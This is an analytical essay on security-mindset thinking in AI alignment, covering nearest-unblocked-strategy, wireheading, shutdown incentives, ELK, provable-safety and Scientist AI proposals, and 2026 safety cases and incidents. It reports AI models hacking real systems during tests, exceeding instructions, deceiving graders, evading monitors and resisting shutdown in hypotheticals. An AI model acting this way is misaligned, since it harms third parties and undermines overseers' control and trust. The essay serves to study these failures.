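Some critics think that the security mindset encourages people to imagine dangers that don't exist. *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism* (lc, 2023) argues that computer security rewards this habit. People remember an expert's correct predictions of break-ins and forget the wrong ones. Nobody notices when a large company avoids a ransomware attack, or when online banking works, as it almost always does. An ambitious expert therefore benefits from listing everything that could go wrong and taking credit for whatever comes true.

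Inexperienced people can also easily invent attacks that sound plausible. lc compares them to chess players who "see ghosts", meaning threats that aren't on the board. The security community's remedy is to demand a working demonstration of the attack, which is the point of the slogan in the title. "POC" stands for "proof of concept", and the rest is a rude instruction to leave if you don't have one.

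lc illustrates this with two imaginary conversations about fingerd, a network program from the 1980s. In one, someone warns its developer that the C language makes memory errors easy, and guesses that an attacker could overwrite the program's instructions. The developer makes the instructions read-only. The guess was wrong, the real attack works differently, and most of the internet goes down. In the other conversation, the developer demands a demonstration. The critic spends eight weeks building one, discovers how the attack really works, and suggests a defence that would stop it. The internet still goes down later, because an attacker finds a way around that defence too.

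Demanding a demonstration improved the defence, but neither conversation led to a safe program. lc admits this and says the pair should have changed the language or the compiler so that memory errors couldn't happen, which would have been deep security. The slogan is a good correction to ordinary paranoia because it keeps people from wasting time on imaginary attacks, but it doesn't replace a design that depends on fewer assumptions.

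Who needs to provide evidence also depends on who is making the claim. A developer can reasonably ask to see a particular flaw that someone says a program has, but a critic doesn't need an exploit to doubt the developer's claim that the program is almost certainly flawless. Some dangers are also worth preparing for before anyone can demonstrate them. Cryptographers held a conference in 2006 on codes that could resist quantum computers, when the best demonstration of the threat was a quantum computer that had factored 15 into 3 and 5.

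The complaint that people notice failures and ignore successes applies strongly to collections of anecdotes, including lists of embarrassing chatbot behaviour. It applies less to experiments that count every run, such as Højmark and colleagues'. It also matters less when one failure is enough to cause serious harm. If nobody has robbed a thousand banks, we learn something about the average bank, but not whether a particular bank's back door is open.

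### One try or many

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for the fourth premise in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They divide the future into a time before AI can overpower humanity and a time after. Engineers can learn from their mistakes in the first period, but in the second the AI must never try to kill everyone, because it would succeed. They write that "Ideas and theories can only be tested before the gap" between the two periods, but have to work after it.

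Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded the AI company Mechanize, reject this sharp division in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They point out that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world, and expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle stage, when people could observe failures and correct them, as they did with cars and planes. OpenAI's models became much more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5 because the company released them, noticed problems and patched them.

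Barnett and colleagues also call the book's theory unfalsifiable, because friendly behaviour from today's models doesn't count against it if the models might only be acting friendly. They argue that a coworker who brings homemade cookies might be planning to poison the office, but nobody believes this without specific evidence.

There is now some specific evidence that good behaviour can mislead. Someone who tested the late o3 version only when it believed the grader would reward honesty would have thought it was honest. But its dishonesty consisted of breaking a promise to finish some code, which is very different from plotting to kill everyone.

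The charge of unfalsifiability also fits some premises better than others. If training had stopped finding unintended solutions as models improved, that would have counted against the second premise. The fourth is much harder to test, because the failures it concerns haven't happened and nobody wants to cause them as a test.

Patching works only if developers can see the problem and still have control when it appears. The AI researcher Yann LeCun once wrote that developers would have to be "rather incompetent" not to have a way to add new terms to an AI's objective when it behaved badly. Pace (2019), in *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, objects that this works only if nothing powerful is exploiting the flaw in the meantime. If a government's computers aren't secure, an attacker may already be inside by the time anyone notices.

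Pace distinguishes making a system useful from making it secure. Suppose prison guards watch prisoners in one office block, rewarding good work and punishing bad. The prisoners do more useful work there, but those who want to dig a tunnel can do it in the next block. Similarly, understanding an AI system a little better may help developers get useful work out of it while bad behaviour moves to parts they don't yet understand. The example assumes that the prisoners want to escape, so it can't show that an AI would, but it illustrates why improvement on a test is weaker evidence if the system has a reason to behave differently elsewhere.

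A failure in July 2026 partly supports both sides. *Your AIs don't do what you want* (2026) discusses OpenAI's report on a security incident involving two of its models during an internal test of hacking ability. Baum treats the resulting attack on the AI company Hugging Face as clear misalignment, but OpenAI investigated and reported it, much as Barnett and colleagues would expect at the middle stage. The two sides still disagree about whether people will be able to correct a failure by a much more capable system.

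Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, takes a middle position in a comment on Pace's essay. Shah argues that if people avoid building a powerful adversary, they never need to defend against one. They could, for example, align systems slightly smarter than themselves and use those to help align the next ones. Shah accepts that this would take some security-like thinking, because the failure rate would have to be very low when a random failure could create an adversary that would be hard to correct. Shah also says this optimism depends on AI improving gradually and would largely disappear if there were good reason to expect a sudden jump.

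## What deep security asks of an alignment proposal

Yudkowsky makes four demands of a design in his 2017 essay for MIRI. Its safety must not depend on how fast AI improves, a demand Shah doesn't share. New methods must wait for approval, and the system must never run a search that would hurt people if it succeeded. The argument for the system's safety must consist of neutral facts.

These demands are meant to address a problem Yudkowsky calls the nearest unblocked strategy. If programmers forbid one bad plan, the AI may choose the most similar plan they haven't forbidden.

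### Forbidding one bad plan at a time

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes a hypothetical AI whose only goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it starts planning to give people heroin, so the programmers subtract 100 points from any plan in which the AI does that. It then plans to give them cocaine instead. When the programmers penalise all officially prohibited drugs, it starts thinking about how to invent a new one.

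In this table, the 100-point penalty comes from Arbital's story and the other scores are made up.

| Plan | No penalties | Heroin penalised | All prohibited drugs penalised | Any drugging by the AI penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell jokes and take out the garbage | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Give people heroin | 90 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Give people cocaine | 85 | 85 | −15 | −15 |
| Invent a new drug and give people that | 80 | 80 | 80 | −20 |
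| Pay humans to give people heroin | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |

The AI picks the plan with the highest score. Each penalty works as the programmers intended, and each time the AI moves down one row. The AI picks the jokes only if the programmers penalise every harmful plan that scores above 10, including the ones they haven't thought of.

In the story, they eventually seem to manage this, and the AI goes back to taking out the garbage. Then it becomes capable enough to stop people from changing its goals, and discovers that it could alter human brains to produce extreme amounts of their own opiates. An allowlist that permitted only telling jokes and taking out the garbage would have excluded this plan too, even though nobody foresaw it.

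Some tasks don't have this problem. Tic-tac-toe has only nine squares, so a programmer who forbids the centre can check that no other square is equivalent. Chess has far too many positions to check, but a chess program has an exact definition of winning, so nobody has to keep correcting its goal. An AI that acts in the real world has neither advantage. Businesses can also get around a ban on a profitable practice by switching to something barely legal. After KataGo learned to handle the old kinds of ring, its attackers found new ones.

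A commenter named Paul objected that nobody is likely to build an AI that maximises something subject to a list of exceptions, because the approach looks doomed. He argued that people who want something they can't define will have to build a system that doesn't maximise an explicit definition. Today's language models partly support his view, since their developers don't write down a formula for happiness. But training with penalties can have a similar result, as in Baum's example of an agent that learns to break rules where the monitor won't notice.

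### AIXI and the reward button

AIXI is the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal learning agent. It considers every environment that a computer program could produce, gives the simpler ones more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward. No real computer could run it. Hutter imagined that AIXI's creators would control the reward, for example by pressing a button when it did something they liked.

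Nick Hay, a student of Hutter's, pointed out that AIXI could get more reward by seizing control of the reward channel, which is called wireheading. AIXI is designed only to maximise the reward it receives, so this wouldn't be a malfunction. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration, includes a small grid world where one square lets the agent replace every reward with about 9 × 10^15, the largest whole number that JavaScript handles safely. The agent earns far less by following the rules of that world.

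Hutter was less worried about this. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, he accepted that intelligent agents might manipulate or threaten the people who reward them. But he thought AIXI would "probably resist" hacking its own reward because this was unlikely to help it survive, much as most people avoid hard drugs. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an agent would need to survive to keep receiving the maximum reward, so it would have reason to protect its electricity supply and spare parts, and to deceive people until it could do so safely. This argument assumes that the agent cares about the reward itself, which a trained system may not.

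Simple repairs don't remove the incentive. *Embedded Agency* (2019) considers building the button into the agent as a sealed box, which could punish attempts to tamper with it. An agent that understands the situation would still gain by taking over the box.

A better repair changes how the agent uses the box. Suppose the agent can either make tea or rewire the box to give a million points. An agent that predicts the box's future output expects 5 points for tea and a million for rewiring. Another agent scores each predicted outcome with the box as it is now, which gives 5 points for tea and perhaps −50 for rewiring. The second agent makes tea, without anyone having to list the ways it could tamper with the box. Daniel Dewey described this type of agent in 2011.

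*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) also removes the incentive to wirehead without listing forbidden actions. The agent treats rewards as evidence about what it should value, and a constraint based on its own beliefs limits what it may do.

Dewey's design drops the assumption that the agent can't reach the button, but someone still has to get the contents of the box right. If the agent learns what people want, it might find it easier to change what they want than to provide it. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of a drug that makes people care only about taking the drug.

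### Safety at any speed of improvement

Yudkowsky once discussed how to measure an AI's improvement so that it wouldn't do too much thinking overnight without people involved. The other person thought an AI was unlikely to improve that fast. Yudkowsky replied that designers shouldn't have to guess, and that the system should measure its own improvement and, after a set amount, suspend itself until a programmer has checked the progress.

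Suppose an AI becomes dangerous once it doubles its score on some set of tests. If a programmer checks it every morning, safety depends on the doubling taking longer than the time between checks. If the AI instead stops after a 10% improvement, safety doesn't depend on how fast it improves.

However, this replaces one unknown with two others: how much improvement is dangerous and whether the tests detect it. An AI might gain only 2% on the tests while becoming much better at deceiving its programmers. The AI also has to wait for the test results before improving further, or speed matters again.

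Yudkowsky accepts that the system might fail because of some other mistake, but considers this a better problem to have than a system that hurts people even when it works as intended. This seems right about speed, because developers can set a low limit and improve their tests but have no control over how suddenly a breakthrough will come.

### New methods that wait for approval

An operator with a suspend button has to be present, notice the danger and press the button in time. Yudkowsky wants the AI to wait for a "Yes" before it uses a new capability, which applies default deny to the AI's own discoveries. If the operator is asleep, the AI keeps waiting.

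Approval doesn't protect people who can't judge what they are approving. *Embedded Agency* compares a capable AI helping a confused human to an adult helping a toddler. The toddler can seem to want almost anything, depending on how the adult asks. An operator who has to approve a method invented by a much more capable AI may be in the toddler's position.

Human review is much less reliable when the AI is trying to win approval. Suppose reviewers would wrongly approve one harmful plan in 1,000. If an AI proposes one harmful plan by accident, they will almost certainly reject it. But if it considers 10,000 harmful plans and submits the one most likely to pass, it can choose from about ten that reviewers would approve.

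The alignment researcher Alex Turner gives a more extreme example in *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*. Enhanced humans spend 5,000 years assessing a plan, but the AI can choose from so many plans that at least one would impair their minds and make them give it a huge score. A commenter suggested that they spend the first 4,999 years improving themselves and then refuse to look at any plan they still couldn't assess safely. Turner replied that the AI would still find a plan that fooled them unless their procedure was perfectly robust. He would rather not make high ratings the AI's goal, because an AI that cares about the task itself has no reason to look for plans that fool the reviewers.

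Reviewers can also reject whatever they don't understand. This is safer, but it gives up some of the AI's most useful ideas, and a company with competitors will be tempted to approve those ideas anyway. And when people get too many requests, they start approving everything, as Willison warned about CaMeL.

### Searches that would hurt people if they succeeded

Yudkowsky thinks an AI shouldn't be looking for harmful plans at all, and that trying to block every one it might find is the wrong approach. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* compares the usual approach to building a toaster with one part that heats the toast and a tiny refrigerator that cools it down.

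Suppose developers want to keep an AI off the internet. If they only disconnect it, they have to block every route it might find, such as persuading an operator to help or using its memory chips to produce cellphone signals. Arbital recommends first designing an AI that wouldn't use the internet even if it had access, and then disconnecting it anyway. The disconnection is then a backup, like the containment shell around a nuclear reactor that is designed not to melt down.

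Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety* asks what an AI would do if it suddenly knew everything and could bring about any outcome. If it would do something destructive, the developers should treat that as a bug now, even if the AI is far too weak to do it. NASA wouldn't accept software that would blow up a rocket when four planets line up, even if that won't happen for a century, because the fault suggests a more general mistake. The happiness AI already fails this test at the stage when it is telling jokes. An AI that doesn't know how to use unlimited power well can still pass, as long as it detects the change and suspends itself.

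*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an agent that wouldn't try to seize its reward channel. The agent has several theories of where its reward comes from. Taking over the keyboard looks excellent if the reward is whatever number someone types on it, but bad if the reward depends on satisfying the operators. An ordinary agent might take over the keyboard to find out which theory is right. The pessimistic agent judges each plan by the least favourable theory it takes seriously, so it leaves the keyboard alone. This works only if it takes seriously the theory that its reward depends on satisfying the operators.

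It's hard to separate harmful searches from useful ones. An AI can't fetch coffee if someone has switched it off, so a thorough search for ways to fetch coffee will include ways to avoid being switched off. Arbital describes what happens when programmers try to fix this:

- If the AI values having a shutdown button, it will prefer that nobody presses it.
- If it values people being able to press the button when they want to, it will try to keep them from wanting to.
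- If it values shutting down after someone presses the button, it may first build another AI to fetch the coffee.
- If the programmers try to stop it from thinking about the button, it may still learn about it, because an accurate model of the world includes the button.

Arbital calls putting the principle into practice "a major open problem".

The demand may be even harder to meet with learned systems, because developers don't write the searches these systems run. *Embedded Agency* suggests that people might meet it for parts they design completely, but that at some point they have to rely on trial and error. Training can then produce a system that runs its own search for ways to reach a goal that only resembles the intended one. For example, a process that selects for making pizza might produce a system that enjoys kneading dough. Developers would need to know whether a trained network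 contains a harmful search, and current methods of inspecting networks can't tell them for certain.

Another commenter on Turner's essay argued that an AI that doesn't look for the highest-scoring plan will lose to one that does. Turner replied that considering every possible plan wastes computing power, partly on plans that would fool the AI's own judgement, and that he usually considers at most three. The commenter answered that people who search this little still fall into cults and crazy ideologies, and that a very capable AI might have to search as much as a whole society. Turner conceded that dangerous ideas might be more common than he had thought, and said he had no proposal for getting the benefits of search without the risks.

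Paul questioned whether the omnipotence test should also cover an AI in which one part becomes omniscient and the others don't. He found this ambitious, and thought designers could sometimes say fairly precisely how large a gap between the parts would be safe. The reply was that the AI should detect when one part gets too far ahead, then limit that part or suspend itself. *Embedded Agency* takes the milder position that a design that works only at certain levels of ability isn't necessarily hopeless, but its developers need strong reasons to think the system is at the right level.

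### Assumptions written as neutral facts

An alignment proposal should state its assumptions in neutral terms, under the same rule that kept Amber from writing that a password was "too hard" to guess. Suppose a developer writes that the operator will stop the AI "in time". A neutral version would be that the operator presses the stop button within 60 seconds of an alarm, and that no harmful action takes less than 60 seconds. The phrase "in time" hid the second assumption, which is a guess because nobody knows how fast the AI could do harm.

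Yudkowsky also tries this on a neural network. The network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, a loss function measures its errors, and gradient descent is the usual way to adjust the weights so that the errors shrink. His statement has three parts:

1. Some settings of the weights would make the network figure out how to kill the programmers.
2. Gradient descent on loss function L will only reach settings inside a subspace Q, which has properties P.
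3. A space with properties P contains no settings that would figure out how to kill the programmers.

The logic is valid, because if training can only end inside Q, and Q contains no such settings, training can't produce one. But Yudkowsky doesn't say what L, Q and P are, so there is no specific claim to prove yet.

It's easy to choose a property P that makes either part 2 or part 3 true. Suppose P means that no weight is larger than 1. The programmers can guarantee this by having the training program cut larger weights back to 1. But nobody can tell from the size of the weights what the network will plan, so part 3 has no support. Now suppose P means that the network never figures out how to kill anyone. Part 3 is then true by definition, but part 2 is just the claim that training will turn out well. A useful P would have to be something people can prove about training that also rules out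 the dangerous behaviour, and nobody has found one for a highly capable network.

The phrase "figure out how to kill the programmers" also needs to be more precise. A network might do this for one request and not another, or only when it has certain tools. If the developers later train it with a different loss function, they have to establish part 2 again. Yudkowsky admits that the statement isn't properly reduced and still has too much "goal-laden language".

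Some ideas may be impossible to put into short neutral statements. Arbital gives the example of "poisonous", which is a single word, although an exact description of which molecules are poisonous would be extremely complicated. "Harmful to people" is probably even harder to describe exactly. A developer may have to choose between a description too long to check and one that leaves something out. Trying to write such a statement can still reveal that an argument depends on an undefined word. Yudkowsky makes only modest claims for the exercise, and his character Coral calls it "screwy" advice that probably won't work.

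### If no design meets the demands

Nobody has shown that a highly capable AI can meet all four demands, and perhaps none can. In *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Amber makes a similar complaint about Coral's conditions for the drone company and asks her to back down a little. Coral answers that a project leader who tries to bargain with reality will fail. She also says secure projects have to attempt less. She estimates that OpenBSD can't do a tenth of what Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, does, because OpenBSD's developers couldn't review that much code. An AI limited to a few well-understood tasks might similarly meet demands that a general-purpose one can't, though it would be less useful.

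Yudkowsky denies that he is asking for perfection. In *AGI Ruin*, he writes that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment", and that he would accept any method with a significant chance of leaving survivors. This lowers the required probability of success, but we would still need some other reason to expect a design that fails deep security's demands to work. Shah can give such a design better odds than Yudkowsky does because he expects people to have chances to correct AI systems along the way.

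Researchers also have to decide which problems to fix first. If a safety method would make AI a hundred times as expensive to run, hardly anyone would use it, so it may make sense to reduce the cost before dealing with stranger failures. This works only if they have time to return to those failures and can still change the design then.

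## Alignment proposals and safety cases judged by their assumptions

No alignment proposal meets all four of Yudkowsky's demands, but the existing proposals depend on very different assumptions. AI companies train their models on feedback and fix problems as they appear. Researchers have suggested three alternatives meant to avoid some of that method's weak points: the Alignment Research Center's worst-case method, guaranteed safe AI and Scientist AI.

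### Feedback, with fixes as problems appear

With RLHF or RLAIF, developers train a model on judgements of its answers by people or by another model. When someone finds bad behaviour, the developers add it to the training and the tests. The model's safety then depends on four assumptions:

- The judges can tell good behaviour from bad.
- The model also behaves well in situations that the judges never saw.
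- It behaves the same way when it thinks nobody is checking.
- Developers notice dangerous behaviour while they can still correct it.

Judges can be wrong even when nobody means to fool them. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI trained a virtual robot to grasp an object by having people compare video clips of its attempts. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick lines to the scene to help people judge depth, but they could do so only because someone had noticed the problem.

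OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes more recent fixes to the model for long tasks, whose internal use OpenAI had paused. During limited internal use, the model had misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's tests had missed. In one case it published results on a public website, although its instructions were to post them only on Slack. OpenAI turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions for longer and added a monitor that can pause a session. It then replayed some of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor.

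Those replays resemble the fixed attacks in a prompt-injection test, because OpenAI had designed the safeguards around the same failures. The several weeks of renewed use without a serious failure are better evidence, though the period was short and the group of users was limited. OpenAI concluded that "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior".

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other people's systems during tests of hacking ability. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but they had connected it to the internet by mistake. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four cases because it left out a batch. A second search, of about 481 million, found nothing else as serious.

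Anthropic argues that the misbehaviour was narrow. The models kept to the exercises they had been given, sometimes tried to stop, and never hid what they had done. But when researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, while acknowledging that real harm was now more likely. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises criticisms by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, who says Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", then backed away from that claim. The misconfiguration explains how Claude could reach real systems, but not why it kept attacking when it had reason to think they were real.

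Developers defend this approach by saying they learn more from real use than from theory. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* lists "learning from iterative deployment" and using several layers of safeguards among the company's core principles. The approach has more evidence behind it than any alternative because huge numbers of people use models trained this way, but almost all of that evidence comes from models whose mistakes people could survive and correct.

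### A story in which the method fails

Paul Christiano led OpenAI's 2017 work on human feedback and later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), partly to find methods that don't depend on people noticing every time an AI deceives them. Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu set out the problem in ARC's 2021 report, Eliciting Latent Knowledge.

ARC imagines an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and has learned to predict what the vault's camera will show after any series of actions. A thief might take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI may know the diamond is gone, since it needs to understand the theft to predict the footage, but a person watching the footage sees nothing wrong. ARC wants to train a "reporter", an extra part of the AI that answers questions using what the AI knows.

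ARC works on this as a game. A builder proposes a way of training the reporter, and a breaker describes a possible world in which it goes wrong. Three rounds go roughly like this:

| Builder's proposal | Breaker's story |
|---|---|
| Train the reporter on cases where people are sure of the answer. | The reporter learns to say what a person watching the camera would believe. It gives every training answer correctly and still says the diamond is safe when the thief uses a picture. |
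| Give people AI assistants so that they can judge harder cases. | The AI understands a trick that even people with assistants can't follow. |
| Penalise complicated reporters, because honest answers should take less machinery than imitating a person. | The AI thinks about the world so differently from people that translating its knowledge is more complicated than imitating them. |

The breaker's story has to be consistent but doesn't have to be likely, which is reasonable because the builder is the one claiming that a method is safe. A method that survives doesn't depend on guessing correctly how future networks will think. The game also lets a researcher reject an idea in an afternoon without training anything.

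With this approach, ARC may reject methods that would work on every AI anyone actually builds. There may also be no method that works in every consistent story. And if the breaker can't think of a story in which a method fails, Anderson's objection to tiger teams applies, because a different breaker might have thought of one.

In early 2022 ARC offered prizes for new proposals. It received 197 and paid out $274,000 for the best ideas, but nobody solved the problem.

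Researchers have had more success with easier versions of the problem. In 2023, Alex Mallen and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI trained language models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in a question. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the right answer from the models' internal activity. The best kind of probe recovered 89% of the difference in accuracy scores between truthful and untruthful settings, and 75% on questions harder than those it had trained on. This is encouraging, but the researchers knew the right answers and had planted the mistakes themselves, whereas people can't supply the right answers in ARC's hard case.

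ARC has since turned to the more basic question of how to explain a network's behaviour well enough to predict what it will do on untried inputs. In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested ways of estimating how often small language models produce a particular rare output, down to about once in a billion inputs. Methods that searched for inputs leading to that output did best overall. These methods depend on finding such inputs, so they would not help against a trap door that opens only for a 72-bit key, like the one Karger and Schell hid in Multics. ARC hopes that explanations can eventually cover such cases. In early 2026 it published a set of unsolved test cases, which are networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), compared with many billions in leading AI models.

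### Proofs about a model of the world

David Dalrymple and 16 co-authors, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed replacing tests with proofs in their 2024 paper, Towards Guaranteed Safe AI. In their approach, a world model describes mathematically how an AI's actions affect the world, and a specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then checks a proof that the AI's actions will meet the specification, or will meet it with at least a stated probability.

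This design doesn't require anyone to trust the AI, however clever or hostile it is, because the verifier rejects any plan without a valid proof. The design's safety depends on the world model being right about everything that matters, the specification covering every serious harm, and the AI having no way to act except through the verifier.

Engineers have already produced small proofs of this kind. The proof of the seL4 kernel has the same structure, with a mathematical account of the machine in place of the world model. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved some properties of neural networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions. Each network had only 300 units, and the properties concerned its advice for certain positions and speeds. A proof about an AI that runs a laboratory would need a model of chemistry, and one about an AI that negotiates a contract would need a model of people.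 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside £59 million for Dalrymple's programme to work towards such proofs.

Critics think the mistakes would just end up in the world model. In a 2024 essay on the limits of formal verification, Andrew Dickson argued that a proof applies to symbols, and that nobody has a model of human biology, for example, detailed enough to prove that a substance is harmless.

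Suppose, for example, that a self-driving car travels at 20 metres a second and the world model sets its braking deceleration at 6 metres per second squared. The car needs about 33 metres to stop, so the verifier can prove that it will stop before an obstacle 40 metres away. On a wet road that allows only 4 metres per second squared, the car needs 50 metres and hits the obstacle, even though the proof contains no error.

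Supporters reply that a world model can be cautious without being exact. If the model assumes a deceleration of only 3, the verifier will limit the car to about 15 metres a second, and the car will stop in time on both roads. Engineers can also compare the model's predictions with what happens, and have the system switch to a simple, safe routine when the two differ. These are good answers for roads, but they help less with an AI that can discover effects its modellers have never heard of, because nobody knows how large a safety margin to leave.

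The approach still has an advantage over testing because other experts can read a world model and argue about its braking figure, which they can't do with an assumption hidden in a trained network. AI models have also become good at writing proofs that computers can check, so the proofs may be the easiest part of the approach.

### A predictor without goals

Bengio's Scientist AI, described in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, is meant to have no goals or preferences about what happens, so it would have no reason to deceive anyone. One part of it produces theories that could explain what has been observed. Another answers questions by averaging the theories' predictions, with more weight on the more probable theories.

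Bengio wants to use Scientist AI partly as a guardrail for AI agents. Suppose an agent proposes an action and two theories fit the evidence. The first, with a probability of 90%, predicts no harm. The second, with a probability of 10%, gives a 50% chance of serious harm. The average risk is 5%, so a guardrail with a 1% limit blocks the action, while a system that relied only on the most likely theory would allow it. But if the guardrail gave the second theory a probability of only 0.1%, it would estimate the risk at 0.05% and allow the action. The guardrail is safe only if it includes the correct theory and gives it a high enough probability.

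The design also assumes that training a very good predictor won't produce something with goals of its own, and that people won't turn the predictor into an agent. They could easily do this by repeatedly asking it which action would most likely lead to some result and then taking that action. Predictions can also change what they predict. A forecast that a bank will fail may cause customers to withdraw their money, so a system trained on the accuracy of its forecasts might learn to prefer forecasts that come true because people believe them. One proposed remedy is to have it predict what would happen if nobody saw its forecast.

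In 2024, Bengio and colleagues derived mathematical limits on the risk from an agent with such a guardrail and tested them on a toy problem. The limits assume that the true theory is among those the guardrail considers. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea, with about $30 million from donors. Outsiders don't yet seem to have a full version to test. Dung and Mai thought developers might refuse to pay for it, since customers want agents that do things. Using it as a guardrail partly addresses this objection, because companies could keep their agents.

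### Safety cases in other industries

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe for a particular use. It's the closest thing in practice to Yudkowsky's safety story. Britain required oil companies to write safety cases for their offshore platforms after an explosion and fire on one of them, Piper Alpha, killed 167 people in 1988.

Writing a safety case doesn't guarantee that anybody thinks hard. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the Nimrod's safety case had missed the dangers that destroyed the plane. The people responsible had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

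### Anthropic's argument that its models are safe enough

Anthropic began publishing something close to safety cases in 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from misalignment in Anthropic's models as "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026 the company had raised its rating to "low" because of the hacking incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

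Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases the new rating on eight claims:

1. The models are unlikely to be very good at acting without anyone noticing.
2. The misalignment that Anthropic knows about should do little harm.
3. Severe misalignment that is hidden and affects most of a model's behaviour is very unlikely.
4. Hidden misalignment that appears only in certain situations should do little harm.
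5. Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from known misalignment, or from the kind that appears only in certain situations.
6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe from hidden misalignment that affects most behaviour.
7. Anthropic has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong.
8. The risk that someone has deliberately made a model misaligned is low.

Publishing these claims is an improvement because outsiders can now disagree with a particular one. Coral would still want most of them rewritten, since "prevent" and "enough" describe the desired result rather than facts. The seventh claim requires the same judgement that people made badly in the fault-tree experiments, when they estimated the share of "all other problems".

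Describing probabilities in words can also hide large differences in risk. "Very unlikely" misalignment and "somewhat likely" safeguard failure could mean a 2% chance of severe hidden misalignment and a 40% chance that the safeguards fail to contain it, which gives a 0.8% chance of catastrophe. The same words could mean 0.5% and 20%, which gives 0.1%. Multiplying the numbers also assumes that the two failures are independent, and they may not be. A model that was very good at acting unnoticed could pass the alignment tests and also get past the monitoring. Much of the argument therefore depends on the claim that the models lack this skill.

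Part of the evidence for the third claim is Anthropic's experience with earlier models. That experience is useful as long as new models resemble old ones, but past experience is also what led people to trust the Nimrod. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its argument that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. It also included Claude's review of the argument, which is weak evidence if Claude shares the flaws in question.

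In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the argument for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as their best guess, that the risk in July had been low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

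Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. Anthropic and METR's agreement on the rating is less reassuring than it sounds, because they reached it for different reasons and METR's main reason will stop being true if the models keep improving.

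Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points to mishaps that could weaken the argument further. In some training, for example, the grading could have influenced the models' written reasoning. Monitors read that reasoning for signs of bad intentions, and a model may learn to write reasoning that looks good if doing so raises its score.

### Evidence that outsiders can't see

A safety case is much less useful if outsiders can't check it. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access to private data on how much AI was speeding up its research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other AI developers move faster.

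Cotra, who worked on ARC's 2021 report, now works on METR's investigations. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is too early to talk about auditing safety cases, because companies' claims are too vague for anyone to confirm or disprove. For instance, companies report scores on alignment tests, but it's hard to tell whether training just taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra wants outside investigators to look for new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that readers can judge the investigators too. Anthropic's reason for its redactions has some merit, since faster competitors could also increase the risk. But the redactions mean that the public has to trust METR's reading of evidence that METR says has several plausible interpretations.

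### OpenAI takes training off the internet

In August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident in July, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold, as SecurityWeek reported in *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because AI develops new and complicated behaviour at each level of ability, which makes a rigorous argument harder than in aviation or nuclear power.

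OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, reports that the company now trains its models without live internet access, inside isolated environments that teams of its own models keep trying to escape. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before employees can use it, and again before its public release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that OpenAI had stopped training and testing its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after one of them used a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

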